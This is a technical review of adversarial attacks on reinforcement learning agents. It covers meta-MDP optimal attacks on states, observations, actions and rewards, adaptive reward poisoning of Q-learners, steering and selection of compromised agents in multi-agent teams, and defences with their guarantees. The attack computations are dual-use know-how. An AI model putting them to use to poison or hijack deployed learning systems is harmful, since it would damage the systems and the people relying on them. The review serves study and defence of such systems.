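The attacker's task is an ordinary MDP, so the attacker can solve it with standard methods. McMahan and colleagues prove that any optimal policy of the meta-MDP is an optimal attack. This holds because every attack on the victim corresponds to a meta-MDP policy that produces the same events with the same probabilities. Optimality is relative to the attacker's reward function $g$ and feasible sets.

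Their second result concerns the amount of computation. Counting all four kinds of record, the meta-MDP has

$$|\overline{S}| = |S| + |S||\mathcal{O}| + |S||\mathcal{O}||A| + |S||\mathcal{O}||A||\mathcal{R}|$$

meta-states, and at most $|S| + |\mathcal{O}| + |A| + |\mathcal{R}|$ different replacements. The published bound on the number of meta-states is only the last of the four terms, which is slightly too low. In the road example, with two states, two pictures, two actions and three rewards, there are 38 meta-states and the bound is 24. The true number is never more than four times the bound, so the conclusion still holds. The meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the environment, and planning algorithms for MDPs run in polynomial time, so the attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. For a victim that sees its own position on a grid of 100 cells and has five actions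 and three possible rewards, there are 210,100 meta-states, which is well within reach of an ordinary computer.

This result requires that rewards take finitely many values or that the attacker doesn't change them. If a reward can be any number in a range, there are infinitely many records $(s,o,a,r)$. An attacker that doesn't change rewards can drop them from the record and use the average of $g$ for each state and action. The condition seems stricter than necessary, because a false reward doesn't affect anything that happens later. The attacker only needs to know its average gain from the best false reward after each state and action. For example, a hostile attacker that can lower every reward by up to 1 always gains exactly 1 by lowering it by the full 1, however many values the reward can take.

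To plan an attack in advance, the attacker needs complete knowledge of the environment and of the victim's policy. Without this knowledge, it can learn by attacking repeatedly, and standard algorithms find a near-optimal attack from a polynomial number of samples. In every time step, the attacker must see the state, observation, action and reward early enough to change each one.

Seeing the state may be the hardest of these requirements to meet. If the attacker of the self-driving car can read its unreliable camera feed but can't see the road, the attacker has to infer the road's condition from the pictures, as the car does. The attacker's task is then a partially observable MDP, which is in general much harder to solve. The attacker also has to make many poor attacks on the real victim while learning, and the victim has to keep the same policy throughout. The polynomial bound doesn't account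 for the chance that someone notices these attacks.

### Linear environments

Many environments have too many states to list. A common model for them is the linear MDP, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define as follows. For every state and action, the learner knows a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, and

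$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s') \rangle, \qquad R(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta \rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. For example, every action might lead to a blend of the same three distributions over next states. The features are then the three blending weights, and $d = 3$ however many states there are. The learner doesn't know $\mu$ or $\theta$. Jin and colleagues gave an algorithm, LSVI-UCB, whose regret over $T$ steps is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

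McMahan and colleagues state that if the environment and the victim's policy are both linear, with $d(M)$ and $d(\pi)$ features, the meta-MDP is also linear, with at most $\max\{d(\pi), d(M)\} + 1$ features. The extra feature represents the attacker's reward. They contrast this with the older one-move model of observation attacks, which *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) also uses. They call that model's transitions quadratic because each transition multiplies the victim's policy by the environment's dynamics. The meta-MDP puts the policy and the dynamics in separate moves, so each move should stay linear.

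However, the proof has a gap because its formula ignores the earlier entries that each new record repeats. If the road is safe and the camera is accurate, the next record is (safe, safe). The formula gives this record a probability of 1, but it gives (icy, safe) the same probability because it uses only the new entry, the picture. A linear model of this move has to distinguish the states, which takes at least one feature per state, so splitting the time step doesn't keep the number of features small.

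The one-move model turns out to be linear after all. The victim's policy is fixed, so an attacker that knows it can average the environment's features over the victim's actions:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, P(s' \mid s,a) \;=\; \Big\langle \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,\phi(s,a),\; \mu(s') \Big\rangle.$$

The first entry in the brackets is a list of $d(M)$ numbers that the attacker can calculate for every true state $s$ and false state $\hat s$. The observation attack is therefore a linear MDP with no more features than the environment, even if the victim's policy isn't linear, and LSVI-UCB's guarantee applies to it. An attacker that knows only the policy's features can instead use products of the policy's features and the environment's, but it then needs $d(\pi)\,d(M)\,|A|$ features, or 45 with three of each and five actions.

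The guarantee limits how much data the attacker needs, but LSVI-UCB's running time still grows in proportion to the number of actions, which here are the false states the attacker can show. When these states are images, there are too many to try one by one. Sun and colleagues tackled this problem.

### Three attacks on a grid

McMahan and colleagues computed optimal attacks on a 10×10 grid. The victim starts in the top-left corner, and its goal is the bottom-right corner. In each of 20 steps, it moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. It earns 1 for each step in which it enters the goal or stays there, and loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the victim earns 3 if nobody interferes.

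The attacker tries to minimize the victim's total reward. It can act only while the victim is in one of two unmonitored regions, at the top right and bottom left, but there it can make any change on the attack surface it has access to.

| Attack | Victim's total reward |
|---|---|
| **None** | 3 |
| **State** | 0 |
| **Perceived state** | $-100$ |
| **Action** | $-160$ |

The victim's usual route passes through the top-right region, and the victim never reaches the goal after any of the three attacks. The last two totals correspond to entering lava five and eight times.

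The state attack does the least damage of the three, even though it can put the victim anywhere. McMahan and colleagues explain that a victim transported into lava leaves at once. The victim's total of 0 means that it receives no penalty, so being put in lava evidently doesn't count as entering it. The victim sees its true position and never steps into lava by choice, so the state attack can do no worse than keep it from the goal. If the victim lost 20 for every step it spent in lava, the attacker could keep putting it back there, and the state attack might become the most damaging.

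The victim enters lava less often under the perceived-state attack than under the action attack, possibly because the perceived-state attack can cause fewer kinds of moves. The action attack can send the victim in any direction. The perceived-state attack gives the victim a false position so that its own policy leads it into the lava, but a false position can trigger only moves that the policy makes somewhere on the grid. A policy that heads for the bottom-right corner probably rarely moves up or left.

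How the attacks rank by damage therefore depends on the reward rule, the victim's policy and the positions of the lava and the unmonitored regions. In the road example, observation and action attacks did equal damage, and a state attack did more if it came after the car's decision.

Experiments on trained teams also give no fixed ranking of attack surfaces. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on tasks such as controlling robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, with disturbances ranging from random noise to learned attacks. Teams trained with the MADDPG algorithm coped better with disturbed actions, while teams trained with MAPPO or HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Robustness to one kind of disturbance didn't carry over to another. Gu, Shi and colleagues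 (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, criticise testing each method in its own one-off environment. They provide more than sixty tasks in which a tester can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment itself, which would be a better basis for comparing attack surfaces than one hand-built grid.

### Many victims

McMahan and colleagues say that all their results remain the same when the attacker treats several victims as one victim with a joint action. This is correct, but "polynomial" then means polynomial in the size of the joint problem, which grows exponentially with the number of victims. For example, ten victims with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

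The numbers of possible states, observations and rewards also multiply with each added victim. One victim on the grid has 150,000 possible records that contain all four entries. Two victims, each with its own position, observation, action and reward, have 22.5 billion, and ten have about $6 \times 10^{51}$. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) notes the same difficulty in ordinary planning for teams.

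Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems*, computed exact attacks in which several attackers, each with its own budget, show several victims false states. The algorithm works backwards through the game and, for every combination of true states, considers every combination of false ones. They tested it with two victims, two attackers, three locations and five time steps. Victims earned 51% of their normal reward when the attackers' budgets had to last the whole game, and 28% in a separate test where the budgets were refilled at every step. With two victims and three locations, there are only 9 combinations of false states to consider, but ten victims on the 100-cell grid would give $10^{20}$.

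In this model, however, each victim moves and earns rewards independently of the others, and only the attackers' budgets connect them. Without budgets, the attackers could solve a separate small MDP for each victim, and the work would grow in proportion to the number of victims.

Even when victims affect one another, they may do so only in small groups. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) plans with a coordination graph, which represents the value of a joint action as a sum of terms that each involve only a few agents. Suppose ten victims, each with five actions, stand in a line and interact only with their neighbours. The attacker starts at one end and finds the best action for the first victim given each possible action of the second. It then does the same for the second victim given each action of the third, and so on down the line. This takes 25 comparisons for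 each of the nine neighbouring pairs, or 225 in all, instead of almost ten million to check every joint action. In general, the time grows exponentially with the graph's induced width, which depends on the size of the groups and how they overlap, rather than with the number of agents.

This shortcut speeds up the choice of a joint action but doesn't reduce the number of joint states. The sum is also usually approximate, because an action's effects spread along the line over several time steps.

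Treating the victims entirely separately can miss the best attack. Suppose two cars are waiting at a junction. Sending out either car alone does no harm, but sending out both causes a crash. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures this effect as the difference between the damage from a joint change and the sum of the damage from each change alone. The paper's upper bound on the damage grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, but only linearly with the size of the changes to their observations.

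*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does exploit structure, but for a narrower problem, in which an attacker takes over a limited number of agents in a large team with fixed policies. It uses a mean-field approximation, where each agent responds to its own state and to the overall distribution of the other agents' states and actions, so the model doesn't have to track every combination. Choosing which agents to take over is itself NP-hard, and there are 4.4 billion ways to pick 8 agents out of 64.

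Li and colleagues first use records of normal play to estimate how much an attack would reduce each agent's value. They then choose agents to attack one at a time, either by picking the most damaging one at each step or by using reinforcement learning to plan the sequence. In tests with 50 to 400 agents, this approach did more damage than five alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks. In a battle game with 144 agents, taking over 18 of them cut the team's average reward to 505, compared with 731 when the attacker chose the 18 at random. The chosen set may not be the most damaging one, because neural networks estimate the values and the search doesn't try every set of agents.

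Attacks that combine surfaces have been tested on much smaller teams. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, change what some of the agents observe and then alter the actions they choose, in the same order as the second and third moments of the meta-MDP. They consider the best long-run attack intractable to compute, so at each step their attacker makes the changes that most reduce an estimate of the team's future reward. They acknowledge that this can miss an attack that does little harm at first but leads the agents into a trap. Their tests used teams of three and six agents. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines false observations with altered actions, and trains a team to perform well under both.

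## Can the model cover victims that are still learning?

The basic meta-MDP doesn't cover reward poisoning, because its victim has a fixed policy. To cover victims that learn from false rewards, the attacker's model has to keep track of what they retain from one time step to the next.

### Victims with a memory

McMahan and colleagues extend the meta-MDP to victims with a finite memory. The memory $m$ joins every record, and the victim's policy becomes $\pi(a \mid m,o)$. Write $m(x)$ for the memory after the victim has taken in a new piece of information $x$. The rules for observation and reward attacks then become:

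| Record so far | Attacker chooses | Next record | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(m,s,o)$ | $o^\dagger$ | $(m(o^\dagger), s, o^\dagger, a)$ | $\pi(a \mid m, o^\dagger)$ |
| $(m,s,o,a,r)$ | $r^\dagger$ | $(m(r^\dagger), s')$ | $P(s' \mid s,a)$ |

Under the second rule, the false reward enters the victim's memory and can influence every later action. The victim also remembers the action it chose, even if the attacker replaced that action before it reached the environment.

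This version allows several victims with a joint policy, so it applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player repeats its last action if its last reward was at least 3, and otherwise switches. Players who start with mutual defection get 1 each, so both switch and cooperate from then on. Suppose an attacker wants mutual defection and can change each reward by at most 1. After mutual cooperation, it reports 2 instead of 3 to both players, and both defect in the next round. After mutual defection it can report at most 2, so both go back to cooperating. The best it can do is mutual defection in every other round. With a limit of 2, it could report 3 after mutual defection and keep the players there, but this would mean changing the two rewards by a total of 4 in every round. Unlike a reward attack on a victim without memory, this attack requires planning ahead.

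The number of meta-states grows in proportion to the number of possible memories. McMahan and colleagues state that the size of the meta-MDP is polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the victim's policy, where the policy is written as a table with one entry for every history. That table can be very large. In the road example, a morning can produce 12 combinations of picture, action and reward, so a car that remembers the last ten mornings has about 62 billion possible memories.

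Most learning algorithms compress their history into a set of numbers, such as estimated values or the weights of a neural network, and update those numbers after each step. The attacker can treat these numbers as the victim's memory.

### Poisoning a learner whose estimates the attacker can see

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, had already done this for a single learner and reward attacks. Their victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q values. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$, it updates one entry:

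$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the reward. The victim usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random. The state of the attacker's MDP is $(s, a, s', r, Q)$, where $Q$ is the victim's whole table of estimates.

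The attacker can make changes of size at most $\Delta$ and minimises the number of steps on which the table doesn't yet favour the target policy. Zhang and colleagues call this number the attack cost, but it is closer to Liu and Lai's loss because it doesn't include the total size of the changes.

An attacker who can change each reward by at most $\Delta$ can shift a long-run Q value by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and so can close a gap between two actions of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is small enough that this is less than the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, the victim still learns the optimal policy in the end. Below a second threshold on $\Delta$, which is at least as high, the attacker cannot make the victim learn a particular target policy, although the victim may not settle on the optimal one.

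An attack is always possible if $\Delta$ is large enough. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an attack that raises the Q values of the target actions by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lowers the others by the same amount. The attack never has to change a reward by more than $\Delta$ to produce these values.

In the two-state example where staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner is safe if $\Delta$ is below 0.05. An attack that makes it keep moving is guaranteed to exist if $\Delta$ is above 0.95. Neither result covers the values in between, but a fixed change to the rewards works whenever $\Delta$ exceeds 0.5, because the attacker can then raise the reward for moving above the reward for staying.

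### Why it helps to adapt

A non-adaptive attack always makes the same change for a given state, action and next state. An adaptive attack also takes the victim's current estimates into account. Zhang and colleagues compare the two on a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the victim to move right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should keep walking into the wall.

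A non-adaptive attack has to make moving right attractive in every state except the leftmost, so the victim reaches the leftmost state only through a run of random moves. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, it moves left by accident one time in twenty, and each extra state in the row multiplies the expected time to reach the leftmost state by about 19.

The adaptive attack first rewards the victim for moving left. Once the victim has learned to walk into the wall, the attack teaches it to move right in the other states, starting with those furthest from where the victim begins. A non-adaptive attack can't reward a move and later discourage it.

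At each step, the adaptive attack changes the reward just enough to give the attacker's preferred action the highest estimate. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to move left. The victim has just done so, and its estimate for moving right is 0.5. Without interference, its estimate for moving left would become 0.1. To raise this to 0.6, the attacker must add $0.5/\alpha$ to the reward, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. That is 0.56 if $\alpha = 0.9$, but 50 if $\alpha = 0.01$.

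If $\Delta$ is large enough never to restrict these changes, the number of off-target steps is at most

$$k\,\frac{|S||A|H}{1-\varepsilon} + \frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{k} D_\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ is the number of states in which the attacker cares what the victim does, $H$ is the longest possible episode and $D_\varepsilon$ measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. In grid environments this is polynomial in the number of states, but only if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20.

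In the five-state example, Zhang and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps each. The non-adaptive attack from their proof, with $\Delta = 0.2$, left the victim off target for 9,430 steps. The adaptive attack, with $\Delta = 1$, reduced this to 30.4 steps, and a version improved by reinforcement learning reduced it to 13. The two kinds of attack had different limits, but raising $\Delta$ to 1 only slightly improved even the best non-adaptive attack they found. In rows of 3 to 12 states, the number of off-target steps grew exponentially for non-adaptive attacks and linearly for adaptive ones.

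However, the adaptive attack needs large changes. A change of 1 is ten times the usual penalty for a move, and with $\Delta = 0.1$ the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones. The victims also had a constant learning rate of 0.9, so each update replaced nine tenths of the old estimate. A slower learner would have required much larger changes for the same effect.

Including the table in the state also makes the attacker's problem harder to solve. Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on four attack problems. Starting from scratch, it never taught the victim every target action. They suggest that its random exploration didn't find all the states that mattered. When it started from the hand-designed attack, it found better attacks, and in one task on a 10×10 grid it cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to 500.

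The same model covers any learner whose internal state determines its next action and update. For a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q values with a neural network, this state includes the network's weights and the stored experiences it learns from. In a test on a pole-balancing task, Zhang and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the network to keep the attacker's state small. Their attack ruined the trained victim much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) presents attacks that avoid the problem of a large attacker state and need no knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics.

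### Several learners in one state

With several learners, the attacker's state has to include what each one has learned. Two independent Q-learners, each with two states and two actions, add eight real numbers to the attacker's state. This count grows only in proportion to the number of learners, so ten add 40. If each of the ten instead kept an estimate for every joint action in each state, they would add 20,480.

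Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-Agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-State Markov Games*, shows that if each learner updates its parameters from the latest states, joint action and reward, the parameters and the latest step of the game together form a Markov chain. The probabilities of what happens next don't depend on anything earlier.

There is no attacker in Kerzreho's model, but adding one is straightforward. Let $\theta_i$ be everything that learner $i$ stores, and let the attacker replace its reward $r_i$ with $\tilde r_i$. The learner's next parameters are

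$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + f_i(\mathbf{a}, \tilde r_i, \theta_i, s, s'),$$

where $f_i$ is its update rule. The attacker's choices now influence the chain, which makes it an MDP. The other three attack surfaces can be included by splitting each time step into four moves, as in the original meta-MDP. An algorithm whose learning rate falls over time also needs a step counter in $\theta_i$.

In this model, the attacker has to bring these particular learners to the target and keep them there. It no longer has to make the target the only equilibrium, because another equilibrium matters only if the learners' update rules could lead them to it.

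But the state is now continuous, so there are infinitely many meta-states, and the polynomial-time guarantee depends on their number being finite. Rounding each of the eight numbers to one of 20 levels still leaves 25.6 billion combinations, before counting the states of the game. The memory is technically finite because computers store numbers with finite precision, but eight 32-bit numbers have about $10^{77}$ possible combinations.

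Kerzreho offers a different simplification. If the learning rates shrink and the number of updates grows to match, the learners' random path approaches the solution of an ordinary differential equation. An attacker could then plan against one predictable path, although the paper doesn't study this. The approximation requires the learners' action probabilities to change smoothly with their parameters. This rules out Zhang and colleagues' victim, whose action probabilities jump when a different action becomes the highest-valued. Convergence may also be slow. The error bound in the proof shrinks like $N^{-1/5}$, where $N$ is the factor by which the learning rates fall, so reducing the bound to a tenth requires learning rates 100,000 times smaller.

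### Manipulating Q-learners by playing against them

*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) solved a closely related problem with several learners. The manipulator is a player in a repeated game, and its actions affect what the other players earn and therefore what they learn. It doesn't alter the rewards themselves. The state of its decision problem consists of all the Q-learners' estimates.

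The manipulator can compute these estimates without seeing them, because it knows the game, the learning rule and the starting values, and it observes every action. A reward poisoner could do this too, since it knows which rewards it has sent. In a repeated game without changing states, the error from a wrong guess about the starting values fades. With a learning rate of 0.05, less than 1% of the initial error in an action's estimate remains after the learner has taken that action 100 times. A wrong guess about the learning rate would keep introducing new errors.

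Two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, whereas no-regret learners learn to defect. The outcome depends on how the agents learn as well as on the game's equilibria. When a manipulator replaced one of the Q-learners, cooperation fell to 60%, and the manipulator's average discounted payoff was 0.205, versus 0.104 for the Q-learner it replaced. Against two Q-learners whose interests opposed its own, the manipulator reduced its average loss from 0.147 to 0.081. When all three players had the same interests, its planning raised everyone's payoff from 0.159 to 0.240.

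To compute these strategies, Arslantas and colleagues divided the range of each estimate into 100 intervals, or 20 when there were two Q-learners. They also proved an upper bound on the resulting error, but it is far too loose to explain the results. If payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma lie between 0 and 1, the bound is about 177 with 100 intervals, while the manipulator's total discounted payoff can't exceed 5.

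This method becomes impractical when the game has several states. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) considers one Q-learner that defends a network of three computers. The learner's Q-table has 36 entries, so the paper uses a neural network to estimate how valuable each possible table is to the attacker. This attacker did better than one that only maximised its immediate reward, and a larger neural network did better than a simple linear model. The paper's error guarantee requires a sample close to every possible table. Each round of training used five million samples, but there would be 69 billion possible tables even if each entry could take only two values.

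### Steering learners whose update rule is unknown

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* comes closer to reward poisoning with several learners, because its mediator gives the agents extra rewards directly. The state of the mediator's decision problem is the agents' joint policy, and the mediator chooses new extra rewards after each policy update. It maximizes a weighted score for the final joint policy minus the total extra reward it has given. An attacker could use the same method to poison the agents' rewards.

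The paper's main example is a stag hunt. Two players get 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt and one where both gather. A player does better by hunting only if the other hunts with probability above 2/3, so learners who start at 1/2 drift towards gathering. The mediator can pay them to hunt until both probabilities are above 2/3, after which the players' own learning leads them both to hunt without further payment.

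The paper proves that a mediator can bring agents arbitrarily close to any target if they use natural policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when it does better than average. The mediator needs enough time and large enough payments, and the agents must start with a nonzero probability of taking every action.

That result assumes the mediator knows how the agents learn. If it doesn't, it starts with a list of possible update rules, which must include the true one. It can train on simulated agents that follow each rule, but not on the real agents, so its state also includes the probability that each rule is the true one. It revises these probabilities as it observes the real agents.

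In one test on the stag hunt, the agents' learning rate varied randomly around either 0.7 or 1.0. The mediator didn't know which, and it had 500 updates to steer the agents. The table shows how often the final outcome was within 0.01 of the best possible score, with the average total payment in brackets.

| Mediator's strategy | True average 0.7 | True average 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumes 0.7** | 99% (10.6) | 100% (8.2) |
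| **Assumes 1.0** | 13% (7.6) | 100% (5.6) |
| **Updates its beliefs** | 87% (10.5) | 99% (6.1) |

Updating beliefs saves money when the agents learn fast. But a mediator that cares mostly about success would do better to assume the agents learn slowly, even if it sometimes overpays.

Keeping a probability for every possible rule becomes impractical when there are many of them. The paper's alternative is to spend the first part of the attempt identifying the rule, then act as if the best guess were correct. In one test, each of ten agents was one of three types, giving 59,049 combinations. Two of the types learned more slowly when payments were high. The mediator identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps when it chose payments to reveal them, compared with more than 300 steps when payments were random. The final results were close to those of a mediator that knew the types from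 the start.

The task was easier than the large number of combinations suggests, because the mediator saw a noisy reading of every agent's learning rate after each step and could work out each agent's type separately. A real attacker would rarely have such readings.

The paper also describes an experiment with a mediator that saw only the agents' recent behaviour. Two agents played a stag hunt on a grid, using neural networks with thousands of parameters. Without steering, they learned to chase hares, which gave a lower reward. The mediator learned to make payments that led them to hunt the stag together. The proof that steering is possible doesn't cover agents like these, so the evidence that an attacker may not need access to the learners' parameters is so far experimental.

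## What defences exist, and what do they guarantee?

The attacker in the meta-MDP plans against a policy that the victim has already fixed. A victim who expects this can choose the policy that does best once the attacker has responded to it. McMahan and colleagues define the optimal defence in this way, as a Stackelberg game in which the victim commits first:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in BR(\pi)} V_1^{\pi,\nu}.$$

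Here $\nu$ is an attack, $BR(\pi)$ is the set of attacks that earn the attacker the most against the victim's policy $\pi$, and $V_1$ is the victim's expected reward. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the victim plans for the one that leaves it with the lowest expected reward. McMahan and colleagues argue against tailoring a policy to one known attack, because the attacker can switch to another, or lie about its method to lure the victim into a policy that is easier to exploit.

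If the attacker can show the self-driving car any picture, a policy that relies on the camera loses 1 on average, while always stopping earns 0. No policy can guarantee more than 0, because the attacker can show the same picture every morning. The picture then gives no information about the road, and driving without that information loses 0.2 on average.

If no attack comes, always stopping gives up the 0.8 that the car would have earned by trusting its camera. If attacks happen on a share $x$ of mornings, trusting the camera earns $0.8 - 1.8x$ on average, so always stopping is better only if $x$ is above 4/9. The Stackelberg definition does not depend on how likely an attack is. Against an attacker that can fake ice but not hide it, trusting the camera and always stopping both guarantee 0, so both count as optimal, even though only trusting the camera earns anything on a morning without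 an attack.

The guarantee can also be very weak. If the attacker can override any action, the car earns $-1$ on average whatever policy it commits to. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal defence may be useless against an attacker this powerful, and recommend better detection to limit the attacker's feasible changes.

### Computing the defence

To compute a defence, McMahan and colleagues add a fifth move to each time step of the meta-MDP. After the attacker chooses the observation, the victim chooses an action instead of following a fixed policy. The result is a turn-based game in which the attacker sees the whole record and the victim sees only the observation, which may be false.

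If the attacker can falsify observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute. The proof uses an attacker that must show one fixed false observation in each state, which is equivalent to a poor sensor that makes some states look identical. A victim without memory has to take the same action in states that look alike, and finding the best compromise across many such groups is known to be NP-hard. Because this is a special case of the defence problem, the general problem is at least as hard. Other special cases, such as the road example, can still be easy.

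If the victim sees the true state and the attacker can't falsify observations, both sides know everything that has happened when they move. The victim can then work backwards from the last step. Against a purely hostile attacker that changes only actions, the victim's guaranteed value is

$$V_h(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{a^\dagger \in \mathcal{B}(s,a)} \Big[\, r_h(s,a^\dagger) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a^\dagger)\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

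For example, suppose in the last step the car can take a short road worth 1, where the attacker can steer it into a ditch for $-5$, or a long road worth 0.5, where the attacker can't interfere. The short road guarantees only $-5$, so the car takes the long one, and the calculation for the previous step uses 0.5 as this state's value. The attacker sees each action before responding, so the victim gains nothing by randomising and can find its best action by checking each one. The same method covers attacks on states and rewards, and it runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is finite and rewards take finitely many values.

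McMahan and colleagues extend the recursion to attackers with goals of their own, but the extended version can miss the victim's best commitment. Suppose the attacker decides whether the victim enters state X or Y. In Y, the victim gets nothing and the attacker gets 1. In X, the victim can take 5 and leave the attacker nothing, or take 4 and leave the attacker 2. Working backwards, the victim plans to take 5 in X, so the attacker sends it to Y. If the victim had committed to taking 4, the attacker would have sent it to X. This problem doesn't arise with a purely hostile attacker, because the victim can't gain by offering it anything.

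On the 10×10 grid where attacks had reduced the victim's score by up to 163 points, the defence algorithm finds a route between the two unmonitored regions. The victim never enters either region, so it receives the full 3 points under any attack. The defence doesn't lower the victim's score here because one of the shortest routes is safe. If the two regions met and blocked the way, the victim would have to risk crossing them or stay where it was and receive 0.

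The defence also extends to several victims with a joint policy, although they may need to coordinate their random choices. The recursion requires the victims to share one reward, since otherwise there is no single total to maximise. Victims with conflicting rewards would be playing a game among themselves at every step, and the recursion doesn't determine which equilibrium they would reach.

### Working back from poisoned rewards

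A victim that plans in this way needs the true rewards, which a poisoner hides. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) showed that a single learner can recover some information about the true rewards if the attacker has made the smallest change that works. The attacker in this paper minimises the sum of squared reward changes while making the target policy better than every other deterministic policy by at least a margin $\epsilon$.

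Take a problem with one state and three actions, where action 1 is the target and the margin is 0.1:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Poisoned reward** | 2.05 | 1.95 | 0 |

The attacker stops as soon as action 1's reward exceeds every other action's by 0.1. A learner that knows this margin can infer that the attacker may have changed the reward of action 2, which is exactly 0.1 lower, but did not change that of action 3, which is much lower. The true rewards must be $2.05 - \alpha$ for action 1 and $1.95 + \alpha$ for action 2, for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. Choosing the two actions equally often earns 2 on average for any $\alpha$, while an undefended learner would always choose action 1 and earn 1.

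In a larger MDP, the learner describes each policy by $\psi$, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. It then solves

$$\max_{\psi}\; \langle \psi, \hat R \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \psi^{\text{alt}} - \psi^{\dagger},\, \psi \rangle \ge 0 \;\text{ for every suspicious alternative,}$$

where $\hat R$ is the poisoned reward function, $\psi^\dagger$ belongs to the target policy and $\psi^{\text{alt}}$ belongs to a policy that differs from it in one state. This is a linear program, so the learner can solve it efficiently. The resulting policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In a four-state example, the target policy's true score is $-0.42$, the defence scores 0.03, and the best policy scores 0.34. (The paper's caption swaps the target policy's true and poisoned scores.)

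A learner that doesn't know the margin has to guess an upper limit. If the guess is too low, the defence does nothing, and the learner follows the target policy. If it is too high, the learner may suspect poisoning in clean data. For example, if the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, there is no attack and the guess is 1, the learner would suspect action 2 and earn 1.5 instead of 2. Random noise in the rewards also hides the exact gaps that the defence relies on. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a margin above the learner's guess, although this requires larger changes.

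Other defences don't assume that the attacker makes as few changes as possible. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) certifies a limit on how much poisoned records can harm a single learner's performance. In the paper's tests, performance is guaranteed to fall by no more than 50% when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned. Earlier work guaranteed this only for up to 0.008% of the data.

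### Learning a zero-sum game from partly false data

With two players, the learner has to recover an equilibrium as well as the rewards. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker that inspects the data and replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records with arbitrary ones. They measure the learner's error as the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone from the strategies the learner returns.

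The learner works backwards through the game. At each step, it uses regression that tolerates outliers to make a low and a high estimate of the row player's values. It solves the game for both estimates and takes the row player's strategy from the low one and the column player's from the high one, so each player plans cautiously.

The games are linear, with $d$ features for each state and joint action. If a game is represented as a table, $d$ is the number of combinations of states and joint actions. Nika and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $Hd\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The factor $d$ makes sense because an attacker can concentrate its edits. Suppose a one-step game has four joint actions with 1,000 records each. By changing 1% of the data, an attacker can falsify 4% of the records for one joint action, which a robust average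 can withstand. If the attacker can change 25% of the data, it can replace every record for that joint action, and no method can then recover its payoff.

The upper bounds depend on which joint actions the data cover. The table leaves out logarithms and the error from limited data, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes.

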